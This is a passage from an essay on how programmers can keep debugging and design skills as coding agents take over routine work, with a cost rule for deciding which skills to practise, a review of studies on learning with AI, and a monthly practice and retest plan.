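A programmer who practises only one kind of decision that models currently make badly will have kept the wrong skill if models learn to make it well within a year.

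This could happen with debugging. A programmer who finds a wrong invoice total may have several possible causes to consider and limited time, so she must pick the check she will learn most from. That takes judgement, but she usually finds out quickly whether she chose well. It should therefore be easier to train and test a model on such choices than on decisions whose results take years to appear.

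Feedback on design comes much more slowly. A firm may not find out for two years whether two services should have shared a database, and the answer can depend on which customers it hopes to win and which engineers are about to leave. A model can't take these things into account if it hasn't been told about them, however good its general judgement. Programmers have this advantage only while they know things the model doesn't, and firms are giving agents more of this information.

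Osmani's claim is also partly about responsibility, which doesn't depend on how good the models are. A firm may want a named person to answer for each release even if a model would decide better. But a person can be responsible for a decision without being good at making it. A programmer whose judgement is worse than her agent's would be approving its choices so that the firm has someone to blame. "Judgement" is too broad a category to call safe, and a programmer would do better to consider each of her skills separately.

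### A rule for deciding

Practice takes time, so a programmer needs some way to choose. A simple rule is to keep a skill if

p × c > k

Here p is the chance that she will need the skill unaided in a given year, c is the harm if she lacks it then, and k is the yearly burden of staying in practice. If she expects to need the skill several times a year, p is instead the expected number of times.

Two skills at opposite ends of the scale are using regular expressions and diagnosing an outage like the one at the online shop. Regular expressions are compact patterns for finding text, such as a short string of symbols that matches every date in a document. The notation is hard to remember but easy to look up. All the numbers below are illustrative, with the programmer's time valued at $100 an hour.

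| | Regular-expression syntax | Diagnosing an outage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of needing it unaided in a year (p) | 90% | 10% |
| Cost of lacking it (c) | $50: half an hour with the documentation | $60,000: five extra hours offline at $12,000 an hour |
| p × c | $45 | $6,000 |
| Yearly cost of practice (k) | $800: ten minutes a week for 48 weeks | $2,400: two hours a month |
| Decision | Let it go | Keep it |

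She is nine times as likely to need the syntax as to face the outage, but practising the syntax would be worthwhile only if she needed it unaided more than 16 times a year. Practising for the outage is worthwhile as long as its yearly chance is above 4%.

The second result is less certain than it looks in the table because it assumes that practice would save all five hours. If practice saved only half of them, the benefit would fall to $3,000, barely more than the cost. If the shop also had a second assistant to fall back on and the chance dropped to 5%, the benefit would be $1,500 and she should let the skill go.

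A team may need only a few programmers to keep the skill. If ten programmers each practised for two hours a month, the company would spend $24,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $6,000. If only two practised, it would spend $4,800, and they could cover each other's holidays. The other eight could reasonably let the skill fade, as most programmers did with assembly.

Besides helping in outages, being good at debugging may help her catch faults when she reviews code. Suppose she approves 1,000 of her agent's changes a year and, because she is out of practice, misses one extra fault that costs the shop $5,000. Avoiding that loss would alone justify the two hours a month, for her and for everyone else who reviews code. Nobody has measured how many faults reviewers miss because they have stopped debugging, so this part of the sum is a guess, though it could easily be the largest part.

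The shop loses the $60,000, so it has good reason to give the programmer time to practise at work. If she has to practise in her own evenings, she has little reason to do it.

The rule is hardest to use for design, because the problems with a bad design may take years to appear, and both p and c are hard to estimate. But programmers who still make design decisions at work can practise in little time, since k is only the extra time it takes to draw up a plan before seeing the agent's. Design skill is also slow to recover once lost. If a programmer is unsure whether to keep a skill, it is safer to keep it when practice takes little time and she could not quickly relearn it.

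### Enjoying the craft

The rule treats practice only as a cost, which is wrong for anyone who likes programming. One Anthropic employee tended to do exciting tasks themselves instead of giving them to Claude. For that person, two hours of coding by hand on a Saturday might have a cost of zero or less. If so, skills that fail the rule's test when practice costs $100 an hour would pass.

People differ a good deal in what they would miss. An engineer at Anthropic who had programmed for 25 years called the change the end of an era and said that feeling competent was a core part of their professional satisfaction. Another missed getting absorbed in restructuring code but would gladly give that up to get so much more done. A third had always believed they enjoyed writing code but discovered that they enjoyed what they got out of it instead.

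People hand over the work that bores them, and few love writing tests, so enjoyment is a poor guide to which skills an employer needs. It is still a good reason to keep a skill for oneself. *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) describes one man's 40 years of learning to code. He says he isn't good at it, compares it to painting, and sees no reason to stop and have Claude do it for him. By the rule, he should have given up long ago, because no outage depends on his skills and p × c is therefore close to zero.

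## How can a skill be kept when daily work no longer uses it?

Once an agent fixes every routine bug, a programmer who wants to stay good at debugging has to find other chances to practice. Programmers and researchers have proposed many ways to do this and have tested a few, mostly on students and beginners and often within a single session. No published trial appears to have followed experienced programmers for months to see whether a routine preserved their ability to program unaided, so most of the advice for them is inferred from research on memory.

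### Working without the assistant

The simplest method is to turn the assistant off. In *Programming with LLMs*, Haldar suggests that programmers work without AI from time to time to check that they still can, much as pilots disengage the autopilot. *No AI Fridays*, a campaign by lazilyevaluated, calls for whole teams to do this one day a week. Teams may keep automated code reviewers, because programmers can learn from comments on code they wrote themselves. The only adopter listed is htmx, an open-source library for building web pages, so the campaign is weak evidence that employers are taking up the idea.

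A programmer who works without AI on Fridays loses only the time that AI would have saved her. METR's second trial produced an uncertain estimate that AI cuts task times by 18%. At that rate, she loses about an hour and a half of an eight-hour Friday. If she spends the day on a job that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI, she loses more than seven hours. She can reduce the loss by leaving the work that AI speeds up least for Fridays.

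A programmer who works without AI on Fridays practises only the skills that day's work requires. Building small features exercises syntax and writing code, which come back quickly anyway, and she might go a month without meeting a difficult bug on a Friday. The case for the method is inferred from the memory equation, in which even monthly use helped, and from airline pilots' hand-flying. But the Polish endoscopists regularly worked without AI and their detection rate still fell, although the fall may have had other causes.

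A little unaided practice may not be enough to keep a skill. In *One month without AI*, Bustikiller (2026) describes using AI at work but not on a personal open-source project, and still becoming a lazier and worse developer. Bustikiller used to write tests before code, so that the code would not bias the tests, but at work began having AI write both. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that an unaided hobby project protects a skill only if it uses that skill often.

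### Trying before asking

A less demanding routine is to think through a problem before asking the assistant. In *We should be more tired than the model*, Boykis writes that she felt she was losing control of her code, and now works on a problem for 20 minutes before she turns to an agent. Osmani (2026), in *Don't Outsource the Learning*, recommends writing two or three sentences about the likely cause of a bug before asking for a fix, then using the model's answer to test the theory.

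For debugging, the written guess probably matters more than the 20 minutes spent on a problem. A programmer who sees a wrong invoice total might write "the tax rate is out of date, because only this month's invoices are wrong". If the agent then finds a rounding error, she knows her guess was wrong and can ask which symptom should have ruled it out. Without a written guess, she could easily persuade herself that she would have thought of rounding. Writing a guess also takes only a minute or two, while spending 20 minutes on each of five problems would take an hour and 40 minutes.

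The same routine works for design. Before asking a model whether two services should share a database, she can write half a page on what each service stores, what happens when one fails, and which option she would choose. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) gives a reason to write first. Across 80 programming tasks, people who used a language model turned to generating ideas less often and spent less time on it. Osmani also cites an experiment in which people who had a model from the start of a task made worse decisions, apparently because it had framed the problem for them. Boykis sometimes has the agent consider two approaches, choose one and criticise the other. This is useful, but it leaves the programmer less to come up with herself.

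These findings show what people lose by asking for help first, but they don't show that waiting to ask preserves a skill. The closest evidence comes from the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, and that result could reflect self-selection.

Boykis also writes the first version of some code herself, asks the agent to review it, and makes the changes by hand, one comment at a time. This gives her practice in breaking down problems and writing code, with quick feedback from the review, but she loses most of the time an agent would save. Making the changes by hand should help only if she has to work out how, because retyping the assistant's code made no noticeable difference in the Trio experiment.

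### Asking for explanations

Osmani suggests that programmers working on something unfamiliar first ask the model how it works, what the alternatives are and what drawbacks each has, and request code only once they understand the answers. This takes a few minutes and mainly exercises code reading and knowledge of design.

Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Franco and colleagues with 95 undergraduates new to construction engineering. Students who studied with an AI assistant and a structured way of prompting it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only lecture slides. Students who used the assistant without that guidance scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than the slides group. How students prompted the assistant therefore seems to have mattered a great deal, at least for learning new material. Because the students were randomly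 assigned, the experiment gives some support for this that the six patterns in the Trio experiment could not.

Reading explanations is a good way to learn a new library, but an experienced programmer who wants to keep her skill at finding faults needs to practice finding them. When she reads an explanation of a rounding error, she studies the answer again instead of retrieving it herself.

### Explaining and rebuilding generated code

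Programmers can also explain the generated code themselves. Sankaranarayanan (2026) tested this in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* with 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses. They had 90 minutes to build a web page for choosing university courses, using React, a framework none of them had used professionally. A third worked by hand, a third could insert an assistant's code at once, and a third had to explain each block of generated code before inserting it.

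A second model graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got guiding questions and another attempt. "It adds the course to the list" would fail, while explaining that the page shows the enrolment only after the database confirms it would pass. People needed 2.4 attempts on average.

Sankaranarayanan then took the assistants away and put a bug in every participant's program, so that a course seemed to be added but disappeared when the page was refreshed. They had 30 minutes to fix it.

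| | By hand | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Average score for working features | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| Repaired the fault unaided | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Explaining the code added about a third to the building time, but people who did this still finished well ahead of those who worked by hand. The two AI groups differed in repairs by 38 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 14 to 63), which is unlikely to be chance.

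However, the repair test favoured the people who had given explanations. Each time, they were asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the page holds, and the planted fault was in those updates. Of those who fixed it, 64% said the explanations were the only reason they knew where to look. A fault elsewhere in the program would have been a stricter test. Participants also did the repair straight after building the program, so the experiment shows that explaining code helps beginners understand that code, but not that it preserves general debugging skill.

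A programmer can practice without special software. Before she approves a change, she can close it and write three sentences on what it does, what would break if it were removed, and which case it might miss, then reopen it to check what she wrote.

A harder exercise is to rebuild code from memory. Osmani recommends occasionally rewriting some of the model's code from scratch, partly to find out how much skill one has lost. Boykis reimplements basic data structures, such as the tree that Malouf couldn't implement. The exercise should help with syntax and writing code, because the programmer has to recall what she would otherwise read. It should work better if she waits a few days, so that she isn't just repeating what she has recently seen. Both claims are inferences from the testing effect. A short function might take half an hour, and she should choose one whose logic she expects to need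 again.

### Learning modes

Some assistants have modes meant to help the user learn, such as the Learning and Explanatory modes in Anthropic's Claude Code and Study Mode in OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to Osmani, Anthropic's Learning Mode guides the user towards an answer with questions and stops to have her write some of the code. He thinks it would suit a senior engineer learning a new language as well as it suits a student, but says that almost nobody uses such modes for production work.

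Anthropic mentions these modes in its summary of the Trio experiment, but the experiment did not test them. The best evidence on similar designs comes from school mathematics. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. Those who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower on unaided exams than students who had no AI. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. Hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but the students who received them did 127% better in practice and still showed no clear gain in the exam.

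The trials in programming are less encouraging. In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 students in an introductory Python course to one of four tutors. Two could only ask guiding questions, while the other two gave brief, direct help but no complete solutions. One tutor of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code.

Students were least satisfied with the questioning tutor that could see their code. They rated its help in completing the tasks at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.12 to 4.27 for the others. Of its users, 23% turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups. They also gave the fewest full explanations of a bug they had fixed, though both differences could be due to chance. Every student had an AI tutor and none was tested later without AI help, so the trial provides little evidence about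 lasting skill. It does show a practical problem with learning modes, which a programmer with a deadline can abandon even more easily than a student can.

Another approach is to ration AI use. In the seven-week pilot in *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), 16 master's students had an AI coach with a limit of 25 hints and 15 minutes of use per session. They also had to label any AI-generated code and end each session with a short written reflection. Another 17 students used whatever AI they liked. With groups this small, the pilot could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. Programmers could easily copy the limits with an ordinary assistant and a timer. *EduGuard* (2026) reports better short-term learning with a tutor that often has students trace a loop or predict a program's output, but its pilot had only ten students.

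### Agents that teach

A learning mode slows the work down. *Agents That Teach*, a July 2026 proposal from researchers at Accenture, would let the agent finish the job and teach the developer about it afterwards. Their prototype, SHIELD, is an add-on for a code editor and works alongside Claude Code:

1. The agent records each change it makes, with its reasons, the alternatives it considered and how confident it was.
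2. SHIELD picks out the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the developer seems to know. It drops any that are trivial or familiar.
3. It places a question about a remaining concept in a queue, which the developer can answer in her own words whenever she likes.
4. A model assesses her answer. If she doesn't fully understand the concept, it writes a short lesson based on the change.
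5. After the lesson she answers another question, and SHIELD updates the map.

Suppose an agent changes how a payment system resends failed messages, so that it waits longer after each failure and varies the wait at random. SHIELD might ask why the waits should vary. If the developer doesn't know, the lesson could explain that without the variation, thousands of messages that failed at once would all be resent at once. This would take her a few minutes and exercises code reading and knowledge of design, but not debugging, because the agent has already found the fault.

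The design suits someone learning new concepts better than someone losing old ones. SHIELD can build its first map from code the developer wrote by hand, treating every concept in that code as known. A programmer who last wrote such code five years ago may have forgotten those concepts, but SHIELD would leave them out of its lessons. The final question also comes soon after the lesson, when almost anyone would do well. To protect old skills, the map would have to account for forgetting over time, and SHIELD would have to repeat the question after a month or more.

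The Accenture researchers have shown SHIELD to colleagues and report promising feedback, but they have not yet run a user study, so its effect on later unaided work is unknown.

### What employers ask for

A programmer can keep up few of these routines if her employer disapproves. Some employers have worried more about too little use of AI than too much. Kapani (2026), in *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?*, treats it as a problem that 78% had adopted Claude Code but only 50% used it daily. The remark by Spotify's co-chief executive about its best developers gave its other developers little encouragement to write code by hand. Neither example shows that anyone was punished for doing so.

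The pressure to use AI may be easing at some companies. In October, *Our most prolific engineers* (Kobie, 2026) reported that Amazon had told its software engineers that not every task needs AI. The article described Amazon as one of a growing number of companies discouraging AI use for its own sake. Amazon's use of AI had been surging, and presumably its bill had too. The message gives engineers some room to work by hand, though it was not a policy to preserve their skills.

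Companies that worry about skills have mostly considered general mental exercise. *Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников* (Лубнина, 2026) reports that the file-storage company Dropbox is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles to protect its staff from "cognitive atrophy". Fortune's *The tech attention crisis has hit the workplace* (2026) describes "mind gyms" at the software company ServiceNow, which offer short exercises in focus and critical thinking. On the theory of memory set out earlier, a programmer strengthens the particular things she retrieves, so a memory game should do little for her ability to trace a double charge. Лубнина also reports a more relevant suggestion from partners at Boston Consulting Group, who propose AI-free days modelled on school tests without calculators.

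Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, propose the word "keepskilling" for policies that make sure developers maintain their core skills. They also recommend that teams decide which parts of a system people must continue to understand, and use tools to track which code has had little human attention. They did not test these recommendations.

Code written with an AI assistant may be good material for practising without one. Borg and colleagues had 75 developers extend other people's code without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for code written with an assistant and 173 minutes for code written without one, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the developers made only small additions to a small program, and the code was written before coding agents were common.

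#### Drills, rotas and protected time

The case for the measures below is inferred from memory research and other occupations. An outage drill is the most direct way to practise for an outage. A colleague breaks a copy of the online shop and turns off the assistants, and one programmer has an hour to find the cause while the others watch. They then discuss which checks helped her most. If five people spend 90 minutes each and the colleague spends two hours preparing, the drill takes nine and a half hours of working time, which costs $950 at $100 an hour. The fault should be different each time, so that the drill doesn't become as predictable as the pilots' training in instrument failures.

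Teams could also take turns at hard bugs, with the next person on the rota working alone for two hours before using an agent. This suits bugs that can wait a few hours, but not ones that are losing money. It also may not provide enough practice. If a team of eight gets two suitable bugs a month, each person gets one every four months.

When daily work no longer gives programmers practice at debugging, they can practise on bugs that have already been fixed. Most software projects keep every past version of their code, so a colleague can restore the version from just before a fix and pass on only the original bug report. The programmer can then look for the fault whenever she has an hour.

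All of this practice needs hours that a manager schedules and does not fill with other work. Without them, a programmer who spends an hour practicing on a bug that was fixed last year will look slower than her colleagues.

### A monthly plan

A programmer with ten years' experience might delegate most of her bugs but want to keep her debugging and design skills. She would first do two timed tasks to set a baseline. She would be allowed to search the web with AI search features turned off, but not to use an assistant.

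To test debugging, a colleague collects 30 old bugs from projects the programmer has never worked on, including some caused by a missing step in the code. He randomly assigns them to five sets of six, one for the baseline and four for the quarterly retests, so that the sets differ in difficulty only by chance. She has 15 minutes to find the cause of each bug. He also sets up the software in advance. In the experiment by Borg and colleagues, participants mentioned the effort of setup 25 times, and only one of those comments came from someone using AI.

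To practice design, she takes a decision that another team made years ago and has 45 minutes to write a plan and list what could go wrong. The colleague then compares her list with ten problems that actually occurred, so she gets feedback within the hour.

Her ordinary month takes three and a half hours:

| Week | What she does | Time | Skill | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the cause of an old bug, writing down each guess before checking it | 60 min | Debugging | Inferred from memory research |
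| 2 | Plans a current feature on one page, then asks the agent for its plan and compares them | 45 min | Design, decomposition | Inferred |
| 3 | Finds an old bug in a system she doesn't know | 60 min | Debugging, code reading | Inferred |
| 4 | Explains a generated change from memory, then rebuilds its main function | 45 min | Code reading, writing code | Explaining: tested on beginners in one session. Rebuilding: inferred |

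Every third month, the retest replaces the two old bugs. The plan takes about 45 hours in the first year, or $4,500 at $100 an hour, plus perhaps a day of the colleague's time. Debugging accounts for about $2,350 of this, close to the $2,400 that seemed worth paying to prepare for an outage.

The retest might also help her remember more of her ordinary work. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who used an outside aid did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, this effect almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the aid. But knowing about the quiz did not protect the programmers who had an assistant in the Trio experiment.

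One bad result is weak evidence that her skill has declined. If she can find 70% of such bugs, chance alone gives her score out of six a standard deviation of √(6 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 1.1, and gives the difference between two tests a standard deviation of about 1.6. She would therefore have to find three fewer bugs than before for the drop to stand out from chance. If eight colleagues took the tests and averaged their results, they could detect a drop of about one bug each.

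If a programmer practises a skill and her scores hold steady, she still won't know whether the practice was responsible, because her skill might have lasted without it. A large employer could find out by randomly assigning half of its volunteers to practise only debugging and the other half only design, then testing everyone on both. Each half would be the comparison group for the other, and nobody would have to give up their agents, so volunteers should be easier to find.
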